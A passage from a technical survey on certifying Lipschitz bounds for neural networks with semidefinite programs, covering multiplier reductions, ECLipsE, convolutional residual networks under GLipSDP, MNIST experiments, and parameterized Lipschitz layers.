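The same paper tested a third kind of reduction, on residual networks with MaxMin activations. Its constraint has three terms for the sum of each sorted group, weighted by $\gamma$, $\nu$ and $\tau$, and any two of them are enough. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes in the sum before and after sorting, setting both $\nu$ and $\tau$ to zero leaves only $\gamma(a^2-b^2)$, which allows $b=-a$ as well as $b=a$. Neither this term nor the distance constraint $\lambda(\|\Delta z\|^2-\|\Delta r\|^2)$, where $z$ is the signal entering the activation and $r$ is the sorted signal, changes when $\Delta r$ is replaced by $-\Delta r$. In a residual block, this sign determines whether the branch reinforces or opposes the skip connection.

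A block with one sorted pair shows how much this can matter:

$$y=u-\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}\mathrm{MaxMin}(u).$$

Sorting preserves the sum, so the branch subtracts the mean of $u_1$ and $u_2$ from each of them. The block keeps only their difference and has Lipschitz constant 1, which the program certifies when $\nu$ is available. Without $\nu$ and $\tau$, its constraints also admit a branch that adds the mean, so it certifies 2, the same as the elementary bound.

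The loss of tightness was smaller on trained networks. The experiments used MNIST classifiers with branches of the form $\phi(Wu+b)$ and accuracy above 90%. The norm product uses $1+\|W\|$ for each residual block. Solving times are in brackets.

| Network | Sampled lower bound | With $\nu$ | $\nu=\tau=0$ | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 32 | 15.33 | 29.75 (2 s) | 33.04 (1 s) | 55.64 |
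| 5 layers of 64 | 14.28 | 31.40 (21 s) | 34.64 (11 s) | 53.25 |
| 8 layers of 32 | 8.99 | 21.34 (18 s) | 22.98 (7 s) | 46.60 |
| 8 layers of 64 | 8.34 | 17.88 (371 s) | 18.52 (115 s) | 35.76 |
| 8 layers of 128 | 7.82 | 17.68 (4,629 s) | 18.14 (2,112 s) | 34.90 |

Dropping the terms raised the bound by 11% for the smallest network and by 2.6% for the largest, where it also cut the solving time by 54%. The time reduction is close to that expected from the operation count in the previous section. The largest network has 384 sorted pairs in its residual blocks, so removing $\nu$ reduces the number of unknowns from 1,152 to 768 plus $\rho$. With 896 rows, this should cut the operations per step by about 46%.

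Dropping $\nu$ is therefore a good trade for large networks. Most of the improvement over the norm product remains, because each pair still has its own $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. If we also set $\gamma=0$ and made all the $\lambda$s in a block equal, the improvement for a single block would disappear. The constraint would then allow any $\Delta r$ whose norm is at most that of $W\Delta u$, including one in the same direction as $\Delta u$, and the bound would be exactly $1+\|W\|$.

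Every bound in the table also comes partly from splitting the network and multiplying the bounds of its parts. The first and last layers of these networks are linear, without skip connections. The program covers only the residual blocks between them, and the paper multiplies the result by the spectral norms of the two outer layers. Some of the remaining gap to the sampled values may come from this multiplication.

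For feedforward networks, the paper says that setting $\nu=\tau=0$ doesn't change the solution, and its tests agreed. This isn't true of every feedforward network, though. Feed a number $x$ into all four neurons of a MaxMin layer, add the two outputs of the first pair and subtract the two outputs of the second:

$$W_1=(1,1,1,1)^\top,\qquad W_2=(1,1,-1,-1).$$

Both pairs have the sum $2x$, so the output is always zero. With $\lambda=0$, $\gamma=-2$ and $\nu=2$ for each pair, the constraint terms $\gamma(a^2-b^2)+2\nu\,b(a-b)$ become $-2(a-b)^2$, and the program certifies every positive bound. With $\nu=\tau=0$, the constraints allow the two sums to change in opposite directions, and the best bound is 4, the same as the product bound. The two pairs act like a branch and a skip connection, since a later layer compares their signs.

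### Fixing the multipliers in turn

*ECLipsE* keeps every layer's inequality but chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, starting at the input and fixing each layer's multipliers before moving to the next.

This uses the forward recursion for the junction matrices. Dividing everything by $\rho$ makes the input matrix equal to $I$, so we can start without knowing the final bound. With $l$ layers, the last of them linear, the recursion is

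$$M_0=I,\qquad M_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k\quad(k=1,\dots,l-1).$$

(The paper's $\Lambda_k$ are twice as large, so its formulas contain factors of $1/4$.) Each $M_k$ has to be positive definite. The certified bound is then

$$L=\sqrt{\big\|W_lM_{l-1}^{-1}W_l^\top\big\|}.$$

As with the junction matrices, a larger $M_k$ confines the change in the signal to a smaller region. The recursion has not loosened the bound yet, since it gives the LipSDP bound when we use the best LipSDP multipliers.

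The loss comes from how ECLipsE chooses $\Lambda_k$. It looks one layer ahead and makes the largest possible change in $W_{k+1}v_k$ as small as it can. This means maximising $c$ subject to

$$M_k\succeq c\,W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}.$$

A Schur complement turns this condition into a matrix inequality that is linear in $\Lambda_k$ and $c$. Each layer then needs a small semidefinite program whose unknowns are $c$ and one variable per neuron, with no junction matrices. With one hidden layer, the next layer is the output, so ECLipsE minimises the final bound directly and gives the same bound as LipSDP.

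With more layers, the best choice for the next layer need not be the best for the output. The small program can also have many solutions, and it can't tell which of them will suit the later layers. Take three layers with weights

$$W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,1),\qquad W_2=I,\qquad W_3=\mathrm{diag}(1,2).$$

The true constant is 2 and the product bound is 4. In the first step the largest change comes from the first neuron, so the second neuron's multiplier can be anything between about 0.13 and 1.87 without affecting the objective. The final bound is 2 if the solver returns a multiplier of 1, but 4 if it returns a value at either end of the range, because the last layer doubles the second neuron's output. An interior-point solver tends to return a value well inside the range, which helps avoid the looser bound.

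In the experiments, fixing the multipliers one after another loosened the bound very little. At width 20, ECLipsE's bounds were at most about 1% above those of LipSDP-Neuron, even at 75 layers, where tying the multipliers nearly doubled the bound. For 50 layers of width 40, ECLipsE took 28 seconds and LipSDP-Neuron took 499. According to the paper, ECLipsE's computational complexity is of order $nm^4$ for $n$ hidden layers of width $m$, compared with $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, so the speedup comes mainly from better scaling with depth. With 50 layers, ECLipsE took 1,387 seconds at width 200 and exceeded the 30-minute limit at width 300.

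### Multipliers from a formula

ECLipsE-Fast also ties the multipliers, and this removes the need for a solver. Write $\Gamma_k=W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top$. The method sets

$$\Lambda_k=\frac1{\|\Gamma_k\|}\,I,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M_k=\frac1{\|\Gamma_k\|}\Big(2I-\frac{\Gamma_k}{\|\Gamma_k\|}\Big)\succeq\frac1{\|\Gamma_k\|}\,I.$$

Among all multiples of the identity, this choice maximises the smallest eigenvalue of $M_k$. (The paper's proof prints the last relation as an equality. If it were one, the method would return exactly the product bound. Its improvement over that bound comes from the directions in which $M_k$ is larger than $I/\|\Gamma_k\|$.)

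The amount of computation drops to order $nm^3$. A 50-layer network of width 1,000 took 16 seconds, and the smaller networks in the table took less than 0.01 seconds each. The bounds were again within about 1% of those from the corresponding joint program, LipSDP-Layer. For these random networks, nearly all of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast's bounds and LipSDP-Neuron's comes from tying the multipliers rather than from choosing them one layer at a time.

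That isn't guaranteed, because the formula doesn't include the next layer's weights. For $(\phi(10x_1),\,10\,\phi(x_2))$, it gives a multiplier suited to the first neuron, which has the larger incoming weight, and the resulting bound is 70.9, compared with 50.5 from LipSDP-Layer.

Syed and Hu generalise the formula in several ways. The simplest is to multiply $\Lambda_k$ by a constant $c_k$ between 0 and 2, where ECLipsE-Fast always uses 1. In this example, $c_1=1.98$ recovers LipSDP-Layer's 50.5. Another version gives each neuron its own multiplier without a solver:

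$$\lambda_i=\frac{c_k}{\sum_j|(\Gamma_k)_{ij}|}.$$

This reduction relies on the Gershgorin circle theorem, which bounds a matrix's eigenvalues using the sums of the absolute values in its rows. It also replaces the spectral norm with a sum, which is quicker to compute. With $\Gamma_1=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and $c_1=1$, the formula gives a bound of 10, which is exact.

No single formula gives the tightest bound on every network. Syed and Hu therefore suggest computing several valid bounds and combining them. They point out that the best constants $c_k$ depend on one another in a complicated way, so choosing each separately can't be optimal in general.

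### Layer-by-layer methods for residual networks

The 2024 paper on ECLipsE leaves residual networks to future research, and its main successors don't cover them either. Syed and Hu's bounds and the certificate in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* are both for feedforward networks. The latter adds separate slope limits for each neuron and bounds that hold only near a given input. Wang and colleagues' 2026 work on feedback systems considers a network without skip connections. It uses scalable Lipschitz estimates of this kind, then repeatedly refines the variables that link the network to the rest of the system.

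The recursion itself extends without much trouble to blocks with one hidden layer. Write $M$ for the matrix before the block and $M_+$ for the matrix after it. To find $M_+$, fix the change in the block's output and minimise over the hidden change. Substituting $\Delta u=\Delta y-W_2\Delta r$ into the quadratic form and completing the square gives

$$\begin{aligned}M_+&=M-(MW_2+W_1^\top\Lambda)\,N^{-1}(W_2^\top M+\Lambda W_1),\\N&=2\Lambda+W_2^\top MW_2+\Lambda W_1W_2+W_2^\top W_1^\top\Lambda,\end{aligned}$$

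provided that $N$ is positive definite.

To choose $\Lambda$, we can put $X_-=M$ and $X=cI$ into Lemma 12 and maximise $c$. The inequality is linear in $\Lambda$ and $c$, so this is again a small semidefinite program with one unknown per hidden neuron plus $c$. Maximising $c$ minimises the certified bound from the network's input to the output of the current block.

The matrix $cI$ is used only to choose the multipliers. The recursion then passes on the full matrix $M_+$, which keeps the directional information that splitting would lose. In the example with two blocks that double different coordinates, the first step chooses $\Lambda=1/2$ and gives $M_1=\mathrm{diag}(1/4,1)$. The second gives $M_2=\tfrac14I$, so the final bound is 2. Fixing the multipliers in turn does not loosen the bound here, but a scalar junction doubles it.

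A formula in the style of ECLipsE-Fast is harder to find because the best multiplier depends on whether the branch reinforces or opposes the skip connection, and a spectral norm does not distinguish the two cases. For a single neuron with $w_2=1$, the best multiplier is 2 when the gain is 1 and 1 when the gain is $-1$.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* offers another route, because it lets every neuron have its own slope limits. We could carry the skipped signal through the branch on extra neurons whose slope is always exactly 1, and so write a residual network as a wider feedforward one. For these neurons the activation constraint becomes

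$$-\lambda(\Delta z-\Delta v)^2\ge0,$$

which forces the output change to equal the input change as $\lambda$ grows. In exact arithmetic this loses nothing, but the matrices inside each branch now act on the hidden signal and the skipped signal together, so they have twice as many rows if the two signals have the same width. Carrying the signal on pairs of ReLUs instead, as $\phi(u)-\phi(-u)$, would work with the original ECLipsE but would bring back the looseness of that expression.

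### Random projections

Random projection is a general way of shrinking large problems, and here it matters a great deal which part of the program we project. Projecting the unknowns is safe. For example, we could draw a few random diagonal matrices $D_1,\dots,D_s$ with nonnegative entries and only allow multipliers of the form

$$\Lambda=t_1D_1+\dots+t_sD_s,\qquad t_j\ge0.$$

This is a restriction, like tying, so any bound it certifies is valid. If the $D_j$ include the identity, the bound can't be worse than LipSDP-Layer's.

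Projecting the matrix inequality is not safe, because the program can then return a $\rho$ that is too small. Let $M$ be the large LipSDP matrix and $V$ a random matrix with fewer columns than rows. Replacing $M\succeq0$ with the smaller condition $V^\top MV\succeq0$ weakens the constraint, since it checks the quadratic form only for vectors in the range of $V$.

The one-neuron network $f(x)=2\,\phi(3x)$ is enough to show the problem. Its matrix has rows $(\rho,-3\lambda)$ and $(-3\lambda,2\lambda-4)$. Checking only the vector $(1,1)$ leaves the condition

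$$\rho\ge4\lambda+4.$$

The minimum is at $\lambda=0$, where $\rho=4$, so the program returns 2. If $\phi$ is the ReLU, however, the network's Lipschitz constant is 6.

More random directions would bring the value closer to LipSDP's optimum, but from below. The value can still be used to check the other reductions, because LipSDP's optimum must lie between it and any bound they certify. To turn the projected solution into a certificate, we have to keep only the multipliers and recompute $\rho$ from the full inequality, as with an inaccurate solver. But there may be no valid $\rho$ for those multipliers. In the example, no $\rho$ works with $\lambda=0$, and we would have to raise the multiplier above 2 to get any bound.

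## Convolutional blocks and measured bounds for 18-layer residual networks

A convolution applies the same small set of weights, its kernel, at every position in an image. Because it is linear, we could write it as a weight matrix and use the inequalities for fully connected layers, but the matrices would be very large. A 3-by-3 convolution with 32 input channels and 32 output channels has 9,216 weights. On a 14-by-14 image, each signal has 6,272 entries, the full weight matrix has 39 million entries (mostly zeros), and an unrestricted junction matrix for one such signal has almost 20 million unknowns.

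Pauli and colleagues tried LipSDP with full matrices on convolutional networks for images of this size. Only one network, with two layers of eight channels, fitted in memory, and LipSDP took more than 5,000 times as long on it as GLipSDP.

### A memory in place of the large matrix

The alternative is to read the signal one position at a time and keep a small memory of what came before. Take the one-dimensional convolution $y_i=u_i+u_{i-1}$, and let the memory $x_i$ hold the previous entry $u_{i-1}$. Then $x_{i+1}=u_i$ and $y_i=x_i+u_i$. The general form, apart from biases, is

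$$x_{i+1}=Ax_i+Bu_i,\qquad y_i=Cx_i+Du_i,$$

and here $A=0$ and $B=C=D=1$. These matrices depend on the kernel but not on the length of the signal.

To certify such a layer, we introduce a positive semidefinite matrix $P$ that measures changes in the memory, and require at every position that

$$\Delta x_i^\top P\Delta x_i+\Delta u_i^\top X_-\Delta u_i\ \ge\ \Delta x_{i+1}^\top P\Delta x_{i+1}+\Delta y_i^\top X\Delta y_i.$$

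When we add this up over all positions, each memory term appears once on either side and cancels. The memory starts at zero, so what remains is $\sum_i\Delta u_i^\top X_-\Delta u_i\ge\sum_i\Delta y_i^\top X\Delta y_i$, the usual condition on a layer. As a matrix inequality,

$$\begin{bmatrix}P&0\\0&X_-\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{bmatrix}^\top\begin{bmatrix}P&0\\0&X\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

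In the example, with $X=1$ and $X_-=\rho$, this becomes $\rho\ge P+1+1/(P-1)$ with $P>1$. The best choice is $P=2$, which gives $\rho=4$ and $L=2$. No smaller bound holds for signals of every length. For a signal with seven entries, the true constant is $2\cos(\pi/16)\approx1.96$, so treating signals as infinitely long makes the bound 2% too large.

Images need a memory in each direction. Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, introduced this treatment of convolutional networks, and GLipSDP builds on it. The two-dimensional state-space description is a Roesser model:

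$$\begin{bmatrix}x_1[i+1,j]\\x_2[i,j+1]\\y[i,j]\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}A_{11}&A_{12}&B_1\\A_{21}&A_{22}&B_2\\C_1&C_2&D\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x_1[i,j]\\x_2[i,j]\\u[i,j]\end{bmatrix}.$$

For a 2-by-2 kernel, the horizontal memory $x_2$ holds the previous pixel in the row, and the vertical memory $x_1$ holds a partial sum, the contribution of the row above to the current output. For a 3-by-3 kernel, each memory is twice as large. With 16 input and 16 output channels, each then has 32 entries, and the inequality has 80 rows regardless of image size. The matrix $P$ now has two blocks, $P_1$ and $P_2$, one per direction, each with 528 free entries.

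In one dimension, the inequality is tight for a linear convolution. In two dimensions it can be loose, because $P$ has no terms linking the two memories, and the gap may depend on how we choose the memories. For a 2-by-2 kernel of ones, however, $P_1=2$ and $P_2=8$ still certify the exact constant, 4.

If an activation follows the convolution, so that $v=\phi(y)$, its quadratic constraint takes over the role of the output equation, as it did for fully connected layers. The result is

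$$\begin{bmatrix}P-A^\top PA&-A^\top PB&-C^\top\Lambda\\-B^\top PA&X_--B^\top PB&-D^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda C&-\Lambda D&2\Lambda-X\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

A fully connected layer has no memory. Deleting the first row and column and writing $W$ for $D$ gives back its inequality.

### A convolutional residual branch

Let the branch consist of a convolution, an activation and a second convolution. Call the two memories $p$ and $q$, with memory matrices $P$ and $Q$, and write $p^+$ and $q^+$ for the memories after an update. If every letter stands for a change between two runs, then

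$$p^+=A_1p+B_1u,\qquad q^+=A_2q+B_2r,\qquad y=u+C_2q+D_2r,$$

where $r$ is the change in the hidden signal. The requirement at each pixel is

$$\begin{aligned}&u^\top X_-u+p^\top Pp+q^\top Qq-y^\top Xy-(p^+)^\top Pp^+-(q^+)^\top Qq^+\\&\qquad-2r^\top\Lambda(C_1p+D_1u-r)\ \ge\ 0.\end{aligned}$$

Collecting terms in the order $u,r,p,q$, with stars for transposed blocks, gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_--X-B_1^\top PB_1&-D_1^\top\Lambda-XD_2&-B_1^\top PA_1&-XC_2\\ *&2\Lambda-D_2^\top XD_2-B_2^\top QB_2&-\Lambda C_1&-D_2^\top XC_2-B_2^\top QA_2\\ *&*&P-A_1^\top PA_1&0\\ *&*&*&Q-A_2^\top QA_2-C_2^\top XC_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

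Without memories, only the top-left four blocks remain, which gives Lemma 12. With 16 channels and 3-by-3 kernels, the matrix has 160 rows. The memory matrices add 2,112 unknowns, compared with 16 multipliers and 136 entries in each junction matrix.

A Roesser model uses only the current pixel and those above it and to its left, whereas residual networks normally centre their kernels. Two centred 3-by-3 convolutions therefore become Roesser models whose combined output arrives two pixels late in each direction. We have to delay the skipped signal $u$ by the same amount, so we replace it in the formula for $y$ with a stored copy. With 16 channels, this takes 32 more memory entries.

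Leaving out the delay can make the bound wrong, not just loose. Suppose a one-dimensional linear branch outputs $-u_{i+1}$, which a centred kernel of length three can do. The block then computes $u_i-u_{i+1}$ and has Lipschitz constant 2. In the Roesser model the branch's output arrives one step late, as $-u_i$, so adding the undelayed $u_i$ gives zero, and the program would certify any positive bound. The first version of the GLipSDP paper uses the undelayed signal in its inequality for convolutional branches with an activation after the addition. This is correct for the paper's definition of a convolution, which uses no later inputs, but not for centred kernels.

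### The same junction matrix at every pixel

For a convolutional layer, GLipSDP restricts the value function to

$$V=\sum_i\Delta v[i]^\top X\,\Delta v[i],$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. The matrix $X$ can weight combinations of channels differently, but it has no terms linking neighbouring pixels, and it cannot vary across the image.

A network with one channel shows what the missing terms can cost. It adds neighbouring entries, applies a ReLU and then takes differences:

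$$v_i=\phi(u_i+u_{i-1}),\qquad y_i=v_i-v_{i-1}.$$

Each convolution alone has constant 2, so the product bound is 4. But the first one magnifies smooth signals most and the second magnifies alternating ones most. The true constant of the network is 2. To see this, let $s_i$ be the slope of the ReLU at position $i$. The change in $y_i$ is

$$s_i\Delta u_i+(s_i-s_{i-1})\Delta u_{i-1}-s_{i-1}\Delta u_{i-2}.$$

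The absolute values of these three coefficients sum to at most 2, as do those of the coefficients that multiply any one input across all the outputs. A matrix has a spectral norm of at most 2 if the absolute values in each row and each column sum to at most 2.

GLipSDP's junction matrix is a single number here. The second layer requires $X\ge4$ and the first requires $\rho\ge4X$, so $\rho\ge16$ and the certified bound is $\sqrt{16}=4$, no better than the product bound. LipSDP with full matrices certifies 2, with every multiplier equal to 2, because its junction matrix can encode that equal changes at neighbouring positions cancel.

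Merging the two layers in GLipSDP's way doesn't help, since the merged inequality keeps a separate memory matrix for each convolution. The remedy is to let one matrix cover both memories, $u_{i-1}$ and $v_{i-1}$. With

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}4&-2\\-2&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad\lambda=2,\qquad\rho=4,$$

the quadratic form at each position is $(2\Delta u_{i-1}-\Delta v_i-\Delta v_{i-1})^2$, so the certified bound is 2. The off-diagonal entry $-2$ plays the same part as the cross block between the skip connection and the hidden signal in a deep branch. Convolutional residual blocks could use such a joint matrix too. With 16 channels, it would add 2,048 unknowns per block and roughly double their number.

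### Strides, pooling and flattening

A convolution with stride 2 moves its kernel two pixels at a time, so shifting the image produces a matching shift in the output only if the shift is a multiple of two pixels. Pauli and colleagues handle this by regrouping each 2-by-2 patch as one pixel with four times as many channels. If the layer before the strided one is an ordinary convolution, the junction matrix for the patch must be block-diagonal with four copies of $X$, even when the strided layer uses only some of the four pixels.

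For example, let $v_i=\phi(u_i+u_{i-1})$ and let the next layer keep every second entry of $v$. Each input affects only one output, and the true constant is $\sqrt2$. The junction matrix gives the discarded entries the same weight as the kept ones, so the certified bound is 2. Flattening, which turns the final image into a vector for a fully connected layer, can loosen the bound in the same way if that layer weights some positions more heavily than others.

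For a pooling layer with Lipschitz constant $\mu$, GLipSDP requires

$$X_-\succeq\mu^2X.$$

Averaging over separate 2-by-2 patches has $\mu=1/2$. This bound is the same for every direction, although averaging removes any change that sums to zero within a patch. Max pooling also needs diagonal junction matrices. It has $\mu=1$ when the patches don't overlap. With 3-by-3 patches and stride 2, one pixel can be the largest value in four patches, so changing it alone can change four outputs by the same amount, and $\mu=2$. The program multiplies $X$ by 4 at every pixel, even though not every pixel can be the largest value in four patches at once.

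The inequality covers the full output of the convolution, including values beyond the image's original border, but networks usually keep only part of that output. Discarding values cannot increase the output change, so the bound stays valid but may become looser.

### Two networks trained on MNIST

Pauli and colleagues tested the method on two 18-layer residual networks that classify MNIST digits. The fully connected one, FC-R18, maps the image to 64 neurons, passes the result through eight residual blocks of width 64 with one hidden layer each, and ends in a linear layer with ten outputs. The convolutional one, C-R18, starts with a 7-by-7 convolution with 16 channels and stride 2, followed by 3-by-3 max pooling with stride 2. It then has eight residual blocks, each with two 3-by-3 convolutions of 16 channels, and ends in 2-by-2 average pooling and a linear layer with ten outputs.

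The experiments compare GLipSDP with the norm product and with split versions, which bound each piece of the network separately and multiply the bounds. Split GLipSDP cuts each of the two networks into ten pieces: the first layer, the eight residual blocks, and the last layer. In C-R18, the last block also includes the average pooling. Split LipSDP applies the older program, which does not model skip connections, so it presumably bounds the branch in each residual block and adds 1 for the skip.

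The comparison also includes LipLT, a method from *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. LipLT applies the loop transformation to the whole network, splitting off a linear part of each activation. It then expands the network into a sum and adds the norms of the terms, so it needs only spectral norms of products of layers.

The table gives the results and the certified radius $m/(\sqrt2L)$ for an image with margin $m=10$. The radius in the first row is an upper limit on what any valid Lipschitz bound could certify with this formula.

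| Method | FC-R18 bound | FC-R18 radius | C-R18 bound | C-R18 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical lower bound | 13.32 | 0.531 | 15.315 | 0.462 |
| GLipSDP, whole network | 13.644 | 0.518 | 101.426 | 0.070 |
| LipLT | 18.619 | 0.380 | 132.048 | 0.054 |
| Split GLipSDP | 24.372 | 0.290 | 176.329 | 0.040 |
| Split LipSDP | 24.893 | 0.284 | – | – |
| Norm product | 25.973 | 0.272 | 343.149 | 0.021 |

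To put the radii in perspective, suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels equally stays within a radius of 0.518 by changing each by up to 4 steps. For C-R18, the radius of 0.070 does not allow even one step. (The same margin need not mean the same confidence in both networks, so the radii are best compared within a column.)

For FC-R18, the true constant lies between 13.32 and 13.644, so the quadratic constraints and quadratic value functions together loosen the bound by at most 2.4%. Solving a semidefinite program for each piece gives a bound only 6% below the norm product, and linking the pieces through junction matrices lowers it by another 44%. LipLT's bound is 24% tighter than split GLipSDP's, although LipLT is much cruder inside each block, because it accounts for how successive layers align.

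For C-R18, linking the pieces lowers the bound by 42%, almost the same proportion as before, even though the junction matrices between the blocks have 136 free entries instead of 2,080. The programs for the individual pieces help much more here, already cutting the norm product almost in half.

Splitting the program saves time. In the first version of the paper, the joint program took 59 seconds for FC-R18 and 98 seconds for C-R18, while split GLipSDP took 4 and 36 seconds. In the revised version, which the table's bounds come from, the split times are 4 and 37 seconds.

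The bounds changed greatly between the versions. The earlier FC-R18, with an accuracy of 97.4%, had a norm product of 443,500, a split bound of 59,040 and a joint bound of 7,265. The norm product depends only on the weights, so the later network must have different weights. Splitting loosened the bound by a factor of 8 on the earlier network and 1.8 on the later one. That is a reason not to expect a gap of 2.4% in general, because a network with a norm product of only 26 leaves much less room for a bound to be loose.

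### What could explain the convolutional gap

For C-R18, the joint bound is 6.6 times the empirical lower bound. Compounded evenly over 18 layers, that is about 11% per layer, so the gap doesn't require a large error at any single layer.

Part of the gap may come from the empirical lower bound, which is too low if the search missed the inputs that the network magnifies most. The search came within 2.4% of the true constant on FC-R18, but that is weak evidence that it works as well on a network with max pooling, where the worst case may need an unusual arrangement of bright pixels. From these numbers, the true constant of C-R18 could be anywhere between 15.3 and 101.4. Computing it exactly would show how loose the upper bound is, but exact computation is practical only for small networks. *ExLipBaB* (2026) calls for more general exact algorithms, partly to provide better benchmarks.

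The best evidence that the treatment of images loosens the bound considerably comes from the earlier C-R18, which had an accuracy of 98.7%. On that network, split LipSDP gave a bound of $9.78\times10^7$ and joint GLipSDP gave $3.616\times10^8$, which is 3.7 times as large. Split LipSDP's bound was tighter despite the disadvantage of multiplying the bounds of its pieces, but it took 77,471 seconds (about 21.5 hours), compared with 98 seconds for GLipSDP. Pauli and colleagues attribute GLipSDP's looser bound to its handling of convolutions as two-dimensional systems. If the same factor applied to the later network, full matrices would reduce its bound to about 27 and close most of the gap. But the later network has different weights, and the revised comparison has no LipSDP value for C-R18.

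Max pooling may also loosen the bounds. On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network without skip connections, the first version of the paper reports a joint bound 31% below split LipSDP's for MNIST, where the network used average pooling. For CIFAR-10, where it used max pooling, the joint bound was 1.5% above split LipSDP's. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the quadratic constraints for max pooling cause this difference, though the two networks also differ in their data and weights. C-R18 has only one max-pooling layer, but its patches overlap, so it can contribute a factor of 2 that the network may never reach in practice.

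The experiment can't separate these causes because FC-R18 and C-R18 differ in shared junction matrices, memories, strides, pooling and edges all at once. A more informative test would change one of these at a time, for example by replacing the max pooling with a strided convolution, or by certifying the eight blocks alone on an image small enough for full matrices to be computationally feasible.

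A separate alignment problem would arise if the program added the undelayed skip signal although the trained kernels were centred. The value 101.426 would then apply to a network whose branches are shifted relative to their skip connections. It would not be a certified bound for C-R18, and we could learn little about tightness by comparing it with 15.315.

### How far these networks are from those in use

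FC-R18 has about 117,000 weights and biases, and C-R18 has just under 40,000. The standard ResNet-18 from 2016 has the same number of layers but 11.7 million weights and biases, about 300 times as many as C-R18. It takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels as input and has up to 512 channels.

The main obstacle is the number of channels rather than pixels. For a 3-by-3 convolution with 512 channels in and out, each of the two memories has 1,024 entries, so the two memory matrices together have more than a million unknowns. An interior-point solver that stored its linear system in full would need almost 9 terabytes for this one layer. ResNet-18 has several such layers, along with projection shortcuts and strides inside its branches.

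Published semidefinite bounds for residual networks seem to cover only networks up to roughly the size of these MNIST classifiers. EP-LipSDP and the ECLipsE methods reach larger networks, but only ones without skip connections. Even on C-R18, the best certificate is too weak for much practical use. For an image with a margin of 10, certifying a radius above 0.4 would require a bound below 17.7, but the joint program certifies 101.4.

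## Building residual networks that satisfy the inequality

The programs described so far take a finished network and search for multipliers that certify it. The alternative is to fix the bound first and train only networks that satisfy the matrix inequality. Training with the inequality as a constraint is slow because it requires projections or barrier functions. In LipKernel, Pauli and colleagues instead use a direct parameterization, a formula that turns any set of free numbers into weights that satisfy the inequality. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the free numbers, and the finished network needs no solver to certify it. LipKernel covers feedforward convolutional networks, so residual blocks need their own formulas.

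### One hidden layer

Set $X_-=X=I$ in Lemma 12 and write $W$ for $W_1$. As before, the off-diagonal block then has to vanish, which gives

$$W_2=-W^\top\Lambda.$$

Only the last block remains, and it requires $2\Lambda\succeq\Lambda WW^\top\Lambda$. With $T=2\Lambda^{-1}$, this simplifies to $T\succeq WW^\top$, and the block becomes

$$y=u-2W^\top T^{-1}\phi(Wu+b),\qquad T\succeq WW^\top.$$

Araujo and colleagues show that this layer has Lipschitz bound 1 for every diagonal $T$ that satisfies the condition. The input weights and $T$ now determine the output weights, and the branch always opposes the skip connection. With one neuron, the branch's gain $a=-2w^2/T$ lies between $-2$ and 0, which is exactly the range where the earlier formula $\max(1,|1+a|)$ equals 1.

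Fixing the junction matrices at $I$ loses no generality in a stack of such blocks, because with plain skip connections, a certified bound of 1 for the stack forces every junction matrix to equal $I$. Only $T$ remains to be chosen.

### Choosing the multipliers by formula

The simplest valid choice is $T=\|W\|^2I$. It gives the convex potential layer, which Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derived in a different way. Let $\psi$ be a function whose derivative is $\phi$. Since $\phi$ never decreases, $\psi$ is convex, and so is

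$$F(u)=\sum_i\psi(w_i^\top u+b_i),$$

where $w_i^\top$ is row $i$ of $W$. The gradient of $F$ is $W^\top\phi(Wu+b)$, and its curvature lies between 0 and $\|W\|^2$. A gradient step of size $h$ multiplies a change along a direction of curvature $\kappa$ by $1-h\kappa$. This factor stays between $-1$ and 1 as long as $h\le2/\|W\|^2$, and the convex potential layer takes the largest such step.

With a single ReLU and no bias, the layer either leaves its input unchanged or reflects it. For $W=(1,-1)$, the reflection swaps the two coordinates:

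$$y_1=u_1-\phi(u_1-u_2)=\min(u_1,u_2),\qquad y_2=u_2+\phi(u_1-u_2)=\max(u_1,u_2).$$

This is MaxMin with its outputs in the opposite order, and Lemma 12 certifies the correct bound of 1. The earlier version with two ReLUs gave a looser bound of $\sqrt2$ because its constraints did not relate the two ReLUs to each other.

Meunier and colleagues compute $\|W\|$ by power iteration, with one iteration per training step and 100 for the final evaluation. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping too early makes the layer's step too long. If the estimate of $\|W\|^2$ is 1% too low, the layer's bound is about 1.02 instead of 1.

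SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which Araujo and colleagues introduced, avoid the spectral norm. They set

$$T_{ii}=\sum_j\big|w_i^\top w_j\big|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}$$

with trainable positive numbers $q_i$. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, $T-WW^\top$ then has no negative eigenvalue. Each neuron gets its own multiplier, and the formula needs neither a solver nor an iteration.

With a ReLU, the $q_i$ do not make the layer more expressive, although Araujo and colleagues expect them to. Multiplying row $i$ of $W$ and its bias by $q_i$, and then setting every $q_i$ to 1, gives exactly the same layer, because $\phi(q_iz)=q_i\phi(z)$. The $q_i$ can still affect training.

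The same rescaling shows how little the choice of multipliers matters here. With $V=T^{-1/2}W$ and $c=T^{-1/2}b$, every ReLU layer of this kind has the form

$$y=u-2V^\top\phi(Vu+c),\qquad\|V\|\le1.$$

Convex potential layers cover every case with $\|V\|=1$, although they use only one multiplier per layer. Tying the multipliers in this way can loosen the bound considerably when we certify a finished network, because its weights are fixed, but during training the weights can change to compensate.

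The SLL formula does not cover some of these layers. Take three neurons with unit weight vectors 120 degrees apart in the plane. Then $\|W\|^2=1.5$, but each row sum is 2 when the $q_i$ are equal, so the branch is 25% weaker than it could be. No choice of $q_i$ brings all three entries of $T$ below 2.

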